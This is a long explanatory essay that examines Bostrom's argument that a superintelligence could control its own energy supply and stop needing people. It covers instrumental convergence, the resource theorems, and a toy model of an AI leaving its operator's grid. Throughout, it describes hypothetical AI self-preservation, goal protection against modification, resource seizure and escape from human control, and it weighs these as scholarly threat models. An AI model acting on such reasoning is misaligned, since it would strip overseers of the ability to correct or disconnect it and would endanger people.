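# Bostrom's argument that a superintelligence could control its own power supply and stop needing people

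## What Bostrom wrote and which claims have to be checked

Nick Bostrom is a Swedish philosopher who writes about risks to human survival. He became known in 2003 for arguing that people may be living in a computer simulation, and he directed the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford until it closed in 2024. Much of his work concerns machines far more intelligent than people. One summary of it is roughly that such a machine could control its own power sources, and human beings would then be unnecessary. This summary combines several claims, some of which Bostrom argued for at length and others he only hinted at.

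Bostrom calls a machine a superintelligence if its intellect greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003) gives examples that don't qualify. Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, could do only one thing. The scientific community can do what no single scientist can, but it is too loosely integrated to count as one mind. The paper also lists "general wisdom" among the fields in which a superintelligence would excel. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) defines intelligence more narrowly, as skill at "prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general", which a machine can have without being kind.

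Bostrom's argument also relies heavily on the distinction between final and instrumental goals. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is something it wants as a means to a final goal. Bostrom gives the example of filling out a tax return. Nobody has a drive to do it, but people with very different aims do it every year because not doing it causes trouble that gets in the way of those aims. Similarly, a machine whose only final goal was to calculate digits of pi would want electricity as an instrumental goal.

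### Two meanings of "power"

The summary is easy to misread because "power" can mean electricity or influence. In 2003, Bostrom warned that such a machine might be "unstoppably powerful", since it would be cleverer than people and could invent new technologies. He did not give electricity as a reason. He used the word the same way in 2012, describing systems "able to exert strong influence on the world". Power in this sense is the ability to bring about outcomes, including control over people.

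Software that runs a regional grid controls a lot of electricity but may have almost no power over people if its operators can easily replace it. A system that influences a government may have considerable power even if its owner has to buy all the electricity it uses. So a researcher who writes that an AI might "seek power" does not mean that it wants power stations, although they might well be useful to it. The growing electricity bill of the world's data centres is not, by itself, evidence that any machine is gaining power over anyone.

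### The texts

Bostrom built up the argument over about twenty years. In the 2003 paper, he expected a superintelligence to speed up every field of technology, and he listed things it would probably develop, including weapons able to disarm a nuclear state, self-reproducing space probes and a cure for ageing. He wrote that the last step, from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, might take "days rather than years". The paper also contains an example still associated with him, a machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible and which resists every attempt to change that goal. Bostrom called all this a cartoonish sketch, which is fair. Much of the technology was to come from molecular manufacturing, and he left open how the machine would get its first factory.

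*The Superintelligent Will* (May 2012) is a more careful piece of philosophy that puts forward two theses. The orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis is that some instrumental goals are useful for so many final goals that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

The bluntest account of the consequences for people is *Why We Need Friendly AI* (Muehlhauser and Bostrom, 2014), a seven-page essay published in the philosophy magazine *Think*, online in December 2013 and in print the following March. Bostrom and Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, argued that a superintelligence with almost any final goal would have reason to take the resources people live on. They added that a machine would not have to be conscious to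 do this, only better than people at steering events towards its goals.

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out later in 2014. Its main addition relevant here is a takeover scenario, which describes how a system that begins as software could come to dominate the world. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom instead assumes that everything goes well, and asks what people would live for if machines did all the work. Human labour is redundant in that book too, but no takeover has occurred.

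### Whose sentence is it?

The sentence saying that a superintelligence could control its own power sources and no longer need humans is a paraphrase. No known passage has Bostrom saying it in those words, so it should not be presented as a direct quotation. He has given many interviews and could have said it in one of them, but finding the remark would change little, since the claim has to be judged on his arguments either way.

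The closest published passage is in the essay Bostrom wrote with Muehlhauser. They write that a machine with almost any final goal "would want to take the resources we depend on for its own use". It would also understand that people object to this, and would therefore regard them as a threat "to be mitigated however possible". Those resources include energy, though Muehlhauser and Bostrom do not single it out. They also expect that a superintelligence could outdo humanity at harvesting resources and manufacturing. Together with the phrase "unstoppably powerful" from 2003, these passages cover most of the paraphrase.

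The word "unnecessary" does not appear in the essay, and adding it changes the argument. In the essay, people are harmed because they hold things the machine can use and would resist losing them. Whether the machine still has a use for people is a separate question. For example, striking workers obstruct an employer who still badly needs them, while people in a city mostly leave pigeons alone despite having no use for them.

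Two passages in Bostrom's 2003 paper come closer to the idea that a superintelligence could stop needing people. In one, he wrote that superintelligence "may be the last invention humans ever need to make". This describes what people would no longer have to do for themselves, and it does not follow that the machine could do without them. The other passage, which mentions self-reproducing probes, is more relevant. A device that mines its own materials and builds working copies of itself far from Earth needs no human labour, so anyone who accepts that such probes are possible has accepted that machines could maintain themselves. Bostrom listed the probes third among eight future technologies and did not elaborate.

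The paraphrase also does not distinguish between two meanings of "unnecessary". People are operationally unnecessary if AI systems could keep running and growing without them. They are economically unnecessary if their work can no longer earn what it costs to keep them alive. A country could reach the second condition while its machines still depended on a few thousand irreplaceable technicians.

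### Where Bostrom stands in 2026

Bostrom thinks the machine he described may be close. "It's all happening now," he told a London newspaper in 2025, as Al-Sibai (2025) reported in *The Man Who Proposed Simulation Theory Has a Dire Warning*. In 2026 he and the podcaster Joe Rogan agreed that superintelligence could arrive within a few years, according to *#2525*, Shortform's summary of their conversation.

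Bostrom also thinks people should keep building superintelligence, even at the risk of annihilation, according to the programme note for *AI Utopia or Catastrophe?* (2026), a May podcast interview from The Most Interesting Thing in AI. He gives his reasons in a working paper on when superintelligence should arrive, where he compares developing it to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal". The condition is ordinary ageing and disease, which will kill nearly everyone now alive unless medicine improves a great deal. Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* summarises his case this way: endless delay only looks safe, because it would itself do large and certain harm.

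The result of this calculation depends heavily on whose lives are counted. The LessWrong post *…it will actually be possible to cure most human disease in ~5-10 years* points out that the comparison with surgery suits someone who puts people alive today ahead of people who may never exist. If the calculation includes all the generations that extinction would prevent, waiting looks much better. Bostrom advises getting to the threshold quickly and then taking the last stretch with care. His phrase for this is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which Mindplex used as its headline. The pseudonymous accelerationist Beff Jezos praised the paper for endorsing acceleration, but that fits only the first half of the advice.

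Bostrom has not taken back his older argument. His writings from 2003 to 2014 describe how building superintelligence could be fatal to humanity, and his support for building it does not show that he now thinks a takeover is impossible. It would also be wrong to quote the takeover scenario as his forecast.

### Six premises

Anyone who wants to get from Bostrom's writings to the conclusion that a superintelligence could secure its own energy and have no further use for people needs six premises:

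1. A superintelligence could have almost any final goal.
2. Energy, matter and security would serve most such goals.
3. It would pursue them far enough to take control from people.
4. It would be able to.
5. It could then run and extend its physical base without human labour.
6. Its own interests would then no longer protect people.

Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), the text of a sceptic's talk in Zagreb, divides the argument differently. Its first premise is that thinking minds exist, whereas the list above assumes superintelligence and covers what would follow from it.

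Bostrom's argument depends on the claim that great intelligence does not bring good values with it. If it did, people would have little to fear from a superintelligence that ran every power station on Earth. Muehlhauser and Bostrom call it anthropomorphic to expect good values from intelligence alone, because an intelligent search for plans can serve any goal. But this premise only concerns which minds are possible, and a machine that wants only to serve humanity is possible too, as Bostrom wrote in 2003. To show that a superintelligence is likely to lack good values, he needs a view about what engineers will build. In 2012 he held that an AI with a simple goal, such as counting grains of sand, would be easier to make than one with human-like values. That is much less obvious now that companies train large models on human writing.

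Without the premise about energy, matter and security, nobody could predict what a machine will do unless they knew its final goal. Bostrom lists three ways to predict a superintelligence's behavior. Its designers may have succeeded in giving it a known goal. Engineers may have copied it from a human brain, in which case it may keep that person's motives. Or one can work out what would be useful to it under almost any goal. Only the last method works on a machine whose goals nobody knows. If that method fails too, the danger remains, but nobody can say in advance that it is more likely to involve energy than anything else.

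A machine that finds energy useful could buy electricity rather than seize it. In his formal statement of the convergence thesis, Bostrom claims only that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain instrumental goals, which does not imply that they would take the grid away from its owners. If the third premise is false, a superintelligence continues to buy its electricity, perhaps in very large amounts, and people keep the means to cut it off.

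A superintelligence might also want control and fail to get it. Muehlhauser and Bostrom compare people facing a superintelligence to chimpanzees, who are in no position to negotiate with humans. But the computer scientist Ernest Davis doubts that more intelligence must bring correspondingly more power. In a review of Bostrom's book, quoted in the discussion guide *Superintelligence 8*, he points out that brains grew enormously before humans appeared, without a matching gain in power. He suggests that a supercomputer might relate to people as an elephant relates to mice, which it does not govern despite having a much larger brain. If Davis is right, the machine would be dangerous, but people could still deal with it.

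Bostrom argued least in these texts for the premise about human labour, but the claim that people would be "unnecessary" depends on it. A machine might control every power station in a country and still be unable to replace a burnt-out transformer. It would then have to keep electricians alive and working, along with the people who feed them and the people who make the spare parts. It might still treat them badly, as rulers have often treated people they depended on, but it would have a reason not to kill everyone. Controlling the electricity supply would not remove that reason, because a data centre's chips, pumps and cables also wear out, and somebody has to make new ones.

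Finally, people could be of no use to a superintelligence and still be safe. Its final goal might include their welfare, or leaving them alone might be easier than fighting them. If the sixth premise holds, people lose the protection that comes from being useful. Whether they come to harm then depends on the superintelligence's other goals and on how much it would take of the resources they need to live.

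The argument needs all six premises to be true, which is less likely than any one of them being true. A reader who gives each premise a 90 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give all six together about 53 per cent. At 80 per cent each, the figure is 26 per cent. These percentages are illustrative, not anyone's estimates. They also don't limit the chance that people become unnecessary, because that could happen without a takeover. Governments and companies could automate mines, power stations and chip factories one by one because machines were cheaper, until the machines could keep going without people.

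## How Bostrom gets from almost any goal to acquiring energy

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom defends the first two premises, that a superintelligence could have almost any final goal and that resources such as energy would help achieve nearly all of those goals. He argues from definitions and examples, without a formal model or experiments, and two of his most important examples are in footnotes.

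### Why intelligence doesn't settle a machine's goals

Bostrom points out that the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill, who seem to have had little in common, had nearly identical brains by the standard of all the minds that could exist. People's sense of what is normal for a mind comes from a very small sample. An artificial mind need not care about food, injury or offspring. An intelligent alien might well care about them because it would have evolved, even though it would probably be much stranger than either Arendt or Hill.

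Bostrom then pictures a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other. His orthogonality thesis ("orthogonal" means at right angles, like the axes) is that an agent could exist at almost any point on the graph. There are a few exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Bostrom notes that the thesis does not mean it would be easy to give a superintelligence any particular goal, including a good one.

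Stuart Armstrong, who was Bostrom's colleague at Oxford, concedes in *General Purpose Intelligence* that the thesis is false if taken literally. He excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals so complicated that they would take five planets' worth of material to write down. For the remaining goals, he argues that anyone who denies the thesis must believe there is some goal that no capable machine could have, even if a rich and determined society spent a million years trying to build one. They must also believe that the society could not pursue the goal itself, because Armstrong counts a society as a kind of agent. This is hard to believe about a goal such as counting sand, since a government that offered large enough rewards could have thousands of clever people doing it within a month.

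Armstrong is more cautious about machines that people could build. He thinks his arguments make the thesis more likely to hold for them but do not prove it. For these machines, he defends the weaker claim that high intelligence puts extremely little constraint on the goals they might have.

Bostrom argues that a machine could be intelligent enough to work out what is right and still not do it. His first argument draws on the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who thought that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act. Believing that a charity saves lives, for instance, leads people to donate only if they want lives saved. If Hume was right, a machine could learn every truth about morality and have no desire to act on any of them.

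Many philosophers reject Hume's view, so Bostrom gives three ways the orthogonality thesis could still be true without it. A machine might have another desire strong enough to override any desire its moral beliefs produced. It might never form those beliefs, however intelligent it became. Or engineers might build a system that has nothing corresponding to human beliefs and desires but still steers events towards a goal.

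The hardest case for Bostrom is one in which there are objective moral facts and anyone who fully understands them must act on them. He uses an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about his future pains in the usual way unless they will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit thinks this is irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could still be excellent at planning, and therefore intelligent in Bostrom's sense. Similarly, a machine might be excellent at planning but lack whatever faculty a mind needs to understand moral facts fully, so those facts would have no effect on it.

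This answer works partly because Bostrom defines intelligence narrowly. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object that the wider argument needs a broader definition. In their view, a machine that escapes human control must have general intelligence, like a person's but greater, and people can reflect on and change their goals. A machine with only instrumental intelligence would be more like a chess program, which plays brilliantly but can't reason about anything beyond the board. Häggström (2021), in reply, accepts that their reconstruction of the argument captures an important part of how many researchers think about the risk.

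Müller and Cannon have a point, since it would be odd if a machine could outwit governments but could not ask whether counting sand was worthwhile. However, it would have to answer that question by its own standards, at least to start with. People who give up a goal usually do so because it conflicts with something else they care about. A machine that cared only about counting sand might reflect for a long time and carry on counting. Reflection would make people safe only if it led machines with very different starting points towards goals that favour people, and Müller and Cannon do not show that it would.

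*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) gives another argument against separating intelligence from values. In living things, perception, learning and reasoning evolved together with needs, so what an organism learns depends on what helps it survive and flourish. Bostrom could accept this, since he says much the same about aliens. The link also gives people little reason to feel safe, because a tiger's intelligence is tied to values too. If machines became like organisms in this way, they would have an interest in their own energy supply from the start.

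### Omohundro's drives and Bostrom's five categories

Bostrom's full statement of the instrumental convergence thesis has two parts. The first is that some things would make success more likely for agents with many different final goals, in many different situations. From this he infers the second, that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) considers the second part much harder to establish than the first.

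Bostrom credits the underlying idea to the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007; published in conference proceedings in February 2008) describes "drives", tendencies that Omohundro expected in sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design unless something explicitly counteracted them. Such systems would try to understand and improve themselves, behave like rational economic agents, protect their goals from modification, avoid harm to themselves, and acquire resources and use them efficiently.

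Bostrom avoids the word "drive" because to him it suggests a psychological tug, like hunger, that willpower can sometimes resist. People feel no such tug to file their tax returns, and a machine need not feel one to secure electricity. It would secure a supply because its plans worked better with one, and if that stopped being true, it would have no remaining urge to do so.

Bostrom and Omohundro also differ on how rational a machine would become. In a 2008 talk, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), Omohundro described someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. This person could drive in circles indefinitely, wasting time and energy without ending up better off. Omohundro expected a self-improving machine to remove every flaw of this kind that it had the resources to remove. It would then be an expected-utility maximiser, an agent that gives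 each possible outcome of an action a score, multiplies each score by the outcome's probability, and chooses the action with the highest total. Bostrom is less sure. If a machine never expects to meet anyone who would exploit its inconsistencies, it may have little reason to spend resources fixing them. His doubt is reasonable, but it creates a difficulty for one of his own examples, which depends on an expected-utility maximiser.

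Bostrom sorts the convergent goals into five categories, beginning with self-preservation. An agent whose goal lies in the future can usually do more to achieve it by still existing then, so it has a reason to survive even if nobody made it value its own existence. But a software agent can move between machines and copy itself exactly, so it might not care about losing one particular computer.

Bostrom treats goal-content integrity, the preservation of an agent's final goals, as even more fundamental than survival. An agent's present goals are more likely to be achieved if the agent still has them later, so it has a reason to stop anyone from changing them. But an agent may sometimes have reason to change its own goals. If its partners can inspect its goals, it might adopt promise-keeping as a final goal so that they will trust it to honour a bargain. It might also delete part of its goals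 if storing that part takes more resources than it is ever likely to be worth.

The third category is cognitive enhancement. Better reasoning generally leads to better decisions, but an agent with reliable expert advice may not need to be clever itself. Bostrom also gives the example of the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and digests part of its own brain. He expects a machine to have a much stronger motive to improve its intelligence if it has fairly unbounded goals and a chance of becoming the first superintelligence, since the extra intelligence could give it control over the future.

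The remaining categories, technological perfection and resource acquisition, lead most directly to energy. Better technology lets an agent produce what it wants more efficiently, perhaps with cheaper materials or less electricity. Acquiring resources gives the agent more inputs.

### Why a machine might never have enough

Bostrom thinks it is entirely unwarranted to conclude that a superintelligence with no society to impress would stop acquiring resources once it had enough computers to run its mind and perhaps some virtual reality. That conclusion might seem to follow because people often gather wealth to gain status, friends or mates, and such a superintelligence would have none of these reasons.

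Bostrom starts from the fact that a resource's value depends on what its owner can do with it. Crude oil, for example, was worth little to people who had no use for it. He argues that a superintelligence with mature technology could turn time, space, matter and free energy into something that served almost any goal. In physics, free energy is the part of a system's energy that is available to do work. *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* (Reilly and Lloyd, 2025) lists it among the physical resources that any computation requires. So even a purely intellectual goal requires physical resources. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, imagined, for example, a machine consuming the Earth to build computers for proving the Riemann hypothesis.

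Bostrom then lists what a superintelligence could do with a surplus. It could think faster or keep running for longer. It could create new lives or civilisations, physical or simulated, if its goals favoured them. It could also build backups and defences, which would be useful even if its only goal were to protect what it already had. These projects could easily use more than one planet's resources.

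Suppose that a superintelligence can build a von Neumann probe, the kind of self-reproducing spacecraft that Bostrom mentioned in 2003. It would need to build and launch only one successful probe, which would then make copies that spread further. Much of the observable universe could come within its reach, assuming nobody else lives there. Bostrom argues that because expansion would take so few initial resources, it could be worthwhile even if each extra star system were of only marginal use.

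Bostrom applies this reasoning to a machine whose goals concern only its home planet. Such a machine could still use distant resources to calculate better ways of arranging the planet and to defend it more heavily. Each additional resource would help less than the one before, but the machine would keep acquiring more if they also became easier to acquire.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) expressed this reasoning mathematically in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*. They model a universe divided into regions, where an agent spends resources on actions in each region. The agent's total score is the sum of the scores it gives to the regions' final states. The agent is indifferent to a region if nothing that happens there changes the score.

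Some plans preserve all the resources they use and produce extra ones. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call such a plan a "cheap lunch" and give the example of solar panels, which take energy to make but later generate more than that. They prove that if the extra resources let the agent achieve a better result elsewhere than it otherwise could, every optimal strategy includes taking resources from the region it is indifferent to. An agent that cares a little about the region still takes resources from it if the improvement elsewhere is greater than the largest difference the region's condition could make to the agent's score.

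In the simplest example, every region is a row of bits. The agent can burn a bit to gain one unit of energy, and it can spend a unit to change a 0 to a 1 in a region it cares about. If those regions have enough zeros left to change, the agent burns all the bits, or all but one, in the region it is indifferent to.

The proofs are easy, as Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge, and are useful mainly because they make the assumptions explicit. The agent is assumed to maximise its score perfectly, which would require near-omniscience. It is also assumed to stand outside the universe it acts on, so a threat to the agent's existence is hard to represent in the model. The theorems therefore support Bostrom's argument about resources more than his argument about survival.

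Benson-Tilsen and Soares also estimate the energy available on the Earth's surface. Each square metre of land receives roughly 10 million joules of sunlight a day, and the biomass on an average square metre contains roughly 100 million joules of chemical energy. By these figures, burning every living thing on a piece of land would yield about as much energy as ten days of sunlight on it. Over longer periods, the sunlight would provide far more energy than the organisms. A superintelligence seeking energy would therefore have a reason to displace people to make room for solar panels long before it had a reason to use people as fuel.

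Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that a superintelligence could take the Earth's resources as well as the far greater supply of energy in space, so that supply would not by itself be a reason to spare the Earth. A machine indifferent to people would leave the Earth alone only if the effort of taking its resources outweighed their value, and it would trade peacefully only while trade gained it more than force would.

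### Electricity as fuel and as a lifeline

Bostrom's categories give a machine two reasons to seek electricity, though he does not discuss power supplies separately. More electricity lets it do more, which falls under resource acquisition, and a secure supply keeps it running, which falls under self-preservation.

In *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013), Omohundro imagines a chess robot whose only goal is to win as many games as possible against good players. The robot can't win games while unplugged, so it has a reason to stop people from unplugging it. This undermines the reassurance that roboticists like to give nervous visitors, "We can always unplug it!" The robot also has a reason to acquire money and computing power. Omohundro expects such systems to develop new ways of using existing resources, including solar and fusion energy, and to use energy efficiently.

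Bostrom's argument about probes and civilisations explains why a superintelligence would want a large energy supply, but a large supply can be insecure. A utility that sold a superintelligence ten gigawatts might be able to disconnect it in seconds. Another superintelligence might run on its own small reactor, with little energy to spare but nobody able to switch it off. Even a machine with modest needs would have a reason to want a secure supply if its goal extended into the future and disconnection would interfere with it.

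Controlling its power supply is only one way for a machine to make itself secure. It could also keep copies in several countries, on grids that are unlikely to fail together, or persuade its operators that disconnecting it would be a mistake. These copies would give it less reason to seize any particular power station, because it would survive losing the electricity there, but it would still need electricity from somewhere.

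*Instrumental Convergence*, on the website accompanying the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, offers a more everyday comparison. Drivers have many destinations, but almost all of them need to stop for fuel sometimes. This explains well why energy is useful for so many purposes, but most drivers fill one tank, pay for it and leave. The argument extends to taking over the petrol station only if the machine always has a use for more fuel and finds itself better off taking it than buying it.

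### A machine that wants only 32 paperclips

Bostrom argues that even a machine with a small task could be dangerous, because it might not stop when it had finished. His example is a machine whose final goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can use more resources to check repeatedly that there really are 32 and that they all meet the specification.

Suppose the machine gives success a score of 1 and failure a score of 0, and starts with a 1 per cent chance of failure. Each round of checking, with repairs if it finds a fault, halves the remaining chance of failure. The first round raises the probability of success by half a percentage point, and the tenth by only about a thousandth of a percentage point. Because even that small gain increases expected utility, an expected-utility maximiser with no better use for its resources will run the tenth round and the hundredth, and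 will acquire more resources if it needs them to continue.

Now suppose that each round sets the machine back as much as a one-in-a-million chance of failure would. The thirteenth round is still just worth running, but the fourteenth is not, so the machine stops. Bostrom himself says that the machine continues only if doing so has no relevant drawback and no alternative has a higher expected utility. If seizing a power station carried even a tiny risk that angry people would destroy the paperclips, a machine that was already almost certain of success would do better to leave the power station alone.

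The example also needs a machine that maximises. A machine designed to accept any plan with a 99 per cent chance of success could stop before the first check. The economist Herbert Simon called this kind of behaviour satisficing in the 1950s. Benson-Tilsen and Soares warn that satisficing may not be safe either, because one way to reach 99 per cent is to build a powerful maximiser to do the job, though a satisficer doesn't need to do this if an easier plan is good enough. Bostrom's example shows that a machine with a small goal could still seek a large amount of resources, but not that most such machines would.

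### A machine that discounts the future

Another possible limit is impatience. Suppose a machine discounts the future exponentially, so that each year of delay reduces a resource's present value by a fixed fraction. Nothing travels faster than light, so the volume of space the machine can reach grows at most with the cube of time. Exponential discounting eventually outpaces cubic growth, so the present value of resources acquired in the very distant future shrinks towards zero. This seems to imply that the machine will eventually stop finding expansion worthwhile.

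Bostrom replies that the present cost of distant expansion shrinks too. Imagine a probe that costs 1 unit to launch and brings in 3 units twenty years later, for a machine that discounts at 5 per cent a year. If the launch takes place T years from now, its net value today is

(3 ÷ 1.05^20 − 1) ÷ 1.05^T.

The part in brackets is about 0.13. Dividing it by a larger number shrinks it but never makes it negative. If launching such a probe is worthwhile today, launching an identical one in a hundred million years is worthwhile too, so the machine has no reason to plan to stop.

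The delay between using resources and gaining them still matters. If the probe took thirty years to bring in its 3 units, the part in brackets would be about −0.31, and the machine would never launch it. Bostrom's reasoning also works best if each new probe starts from the edge of the territory, using material the machine recently acquired. If every probe had to leave from Earth, it would take longer and longer to reach anything new, and eventually no launch would bring in enough to justify the resources it used.

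So discounting does not make a machine stop expanding after a certain date, but a high enough discount rate can keep it from starting. Bostrom accepts this in another footnote, where he lists a very high discount rate among the reasons a superintelligence might not develop a technology. A high rate would not necessarily make the machine safer on Earth, because the machine would have less reason to spend years building new power stations and more reason to use existing ones.

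### Bostrom's qualifications

Bostrom attaches several conditions to his thesis that popular versions often leave out. A technology has to be worth the resources it takes, including those needed to learn to use it and fit it in with existing equipment. It also has to benefit the agent. Mechanical looms made textile production more efficient, but handloom weavers may have had good reasons to oppose them, since their skills were about to lose their value. An agent that can't easily gather resources, or turn them into something useful, may gain too little from acquiring more to justify the effort.

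A superintelligence might also refuse to develop some technology because its final goal forbids it or because it has made a binding promise. The LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* gives the extreme case of an AI whose goal is to use as few resources as possible. Such an AI would be an exception to the tendency to acquire resources from the start, though it might still need a little electricity.

A superintelligence that arrives late may find that rivals have already taken everything within reach. If it only suspects that other superintelligences exist, its best strategy depends on what they might do, and Bostrom admits that nobody fully understands how. He also suggests that a superintelligence might take seriously the possibility that it lives in a computer simulation run by another superintelligence, and might adjust its behaviour to suit whoever it thought was running the simulation.

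These conditions matter because Bostrom's strongest conclusion, that an extremely wide range of final goals would lead to unlimited resource acquisition, is about a singleton. A singleton has no rival able to oppose it, so nobody can punish it for taking what it wants. A machine that still depends on people for electricity could lose the supply it has if it tried to seize more and failed. The argument therefore cannot show by itself that a machine would try to become a singleton. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, similarly finds that instrumental convergence predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power.

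Even for a singleton, Bostrom claims to predict aims rather than actions. Benson-Tilsen and Soares compare this to playing chess against a much stronger program. The human player cannot predict its next move but can be very confident that the program will win. A superintelligence that wanted more energy might take over the grid, cover deserts with solar panels or leave for the asteroid belt. Bostrom adds that it might exploit physical phenomena that nobody has discovered yet, in which case guarding power stations would not stop it from getting energy.

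## Testing whether an AI would pursue the power that is useful to it

A superintelligence could find energy useful for almost any goal and still not try to control the supply. Thorstad has many uses for money, but he says he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. He uses the example to separate three claims. The weakest is that certain means would help agents achieve many different goals. A stronger claim is that many intelligent agents would pursue those means. The strongest is that many would pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, they would permanently disempower humanity.

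Bostrom uses only the word "implying" to get from the claim that power would be useful to an AI to the claim that the AI would pursue it. But pursuit can be mild, as when someone pursues money by asking for a pay rise. Anyone who thinks a superintelligence would take control from people needs the strongest version of the claim that it would pursue power.

Agents can also decline to pursue something useful because the drawbacks are too great. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, says that being a billionaire might help him pursue his ends, but he isn't likely to try, since he values the time it would take more than the money and would probably fail anyway. Some people have told him a superintelligence would face smaller drawbacks. He answers that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so nobody can say what counts as one for a machine without knowing its desires. He is only partly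 right, because the chance of failing depends on skill as well as desires.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives a version of the wider argument that requires only some deployed AI agents to seek power, rather than nearly every goal to lead to a takeover. As Thorstad sets it out, Carlsmith holds that by 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents, and that people will have strong incentives to do so. He also holds that aligned agents, which have the goals their designers intended, will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy. Some misaligned agents will then seek power over people in high-impact ways, and this will grow until all of humanity is disempowered, which will be an existential catastrophe. This version requires Carlsmith to show that alignment is hard, and Thorstad points out that the leading arguments for this also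 rely on instrumental convergence.

### A theorem about keeping options open

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to formalize the idea in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They use a Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning, where programs learn from numerical rewards. An agent is in one of a finite number of states, each of which has a reward, and each action moves it to another state, possibly with some randomness. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy earns the highest total reward, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1.

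To measure the power a state gives an agent, Turner and colleagues ask how well the agent could do from there under one reward function if it played perfectly. They then average the answer over many reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) ÷ γ) × average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V* is the highest discounted total reward the agent can get starting from state s. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for s, because the agent can't control where it already is. The factor in front keeps the result finite as the agent becomes more patient. If rewards are uniformly random between 0 and 1, a state with no exit has a power of 1/2, the average reward for being stuck there. A very patient agent that can choose among three permanent destinations has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three random rewards.

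Turner and colleagues then compare two actions, where the futures open after one include a copy of every future open after the other, possibly with the states relabelled. For any reward function, they consider every way of shuffling its rewards among the states. Under fairly strict conditions on how the states connect, at least as many shuffles favour the action with more options as favour the other. This is what "most reward functions" means in the theorem.

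"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" proves a related result for agents that care only about their long-run average reward. Such agents tend to end up in the larger of two similar sets of final situations. Programmers often represent shutdown as a single state with no exit, so these agents tend to avoid it. In Pac-Man, for example, being caught by a ghost leads to a single "game over" screen, while surviving keeps thousands of other situations within reach. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though most are unrelated to the game's usual score.

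### Choosing between the grid and an independent supply

Suppose an AI system can stay on its operator's grid or switch to an independent power supply. Staying leads to one outcome, because the operator decides what happens next. Switching lets the system choose among three others. The value it places on each of the four outcomes is drawn independently at random, with every number between 0 and 1 equally likely.

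Each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be the best, and three of them are on the independent side, so the system prefers the independent supply 75 per cent of the time. This would be true for other distributions as well. Any four different values can be assigned to the outcomes in 24 ways, and 18 of those give the highest value to an outcome on the independent side.

Now suppose the switch costs c, measured on the same scale. If the best independent outcome is worth m, the system switches only when the grid outcome is worth less than m − c. That has probability m − c when m is greater than c, and zero otherwise. The best of three uniform draws has density 3m², so the share of goals that favour switching is the integral of 3m²(m − c) from c to 1:

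3/4 − c + c⁴/4

A penalty of 0.25, the average amount by which the best of three outcomes beats a single one, lowers the share to about 50 per cent. Unlike the 75 per cent figure, the shares calculated with a penalty depend on the values being uniformly distributed.

A goal that gives weight to people's control has much the same effect. Suppose the system assigns a value of w to its operator's ability to disconnect it, and switching would remove that ability. Each of the three independent outcomes is then worth w less, so w replaces c in the formula.

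| Cost or weight | Share that switches, three outcomes | Share that switches, very many outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | nearly 100% |
| 0.1 | 65% | 90% |
| 0.25 | 50% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 27% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 1% | 10% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% |

As the system becomes more capable, better engineering could bring the cost of a private reactor close to zero, but it would not reduce the weight w that the system gives to its operator's control. Adding options doesn't offset the weight either, because w is subtracted from the value of each one. At a weight of 1, the system stays on the grid however many outcomes the independent supply offers.

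### What the theorem assumes

Turner and colleagues acknowledge that their agents follow optimal policies and can observe everything relevant, while trained systems rarely do either. They also count every shuffle of the rewards equally, although, as they note, "AI designers usually try to specify a good reward function". They do not claim to have proved that a superintelligence would seek power.

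They also show that seeking more power isn't always the best choice for an agent. In one small example, a long road leads to three destinations and a shorter one leads to two of the same three. The long road gives more power, 3/4 against 2/3. But the short road is better under two-thirds of random reward functions, because in those cases it leads to the best of the three destinations and the long road would be a detour.

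Thorstad objects to the shuffling itself, using his own preferences as an example. He would much rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Swapping the values he places on those two acts would make him a robber, but that doesn't show he could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of things he could do to her would greatly increase the number of shuffles that favour crime without making him any more dangerous. If a machine has learned its values from reasonably good training, we learn little about what it will do by counting the other values it might have had.

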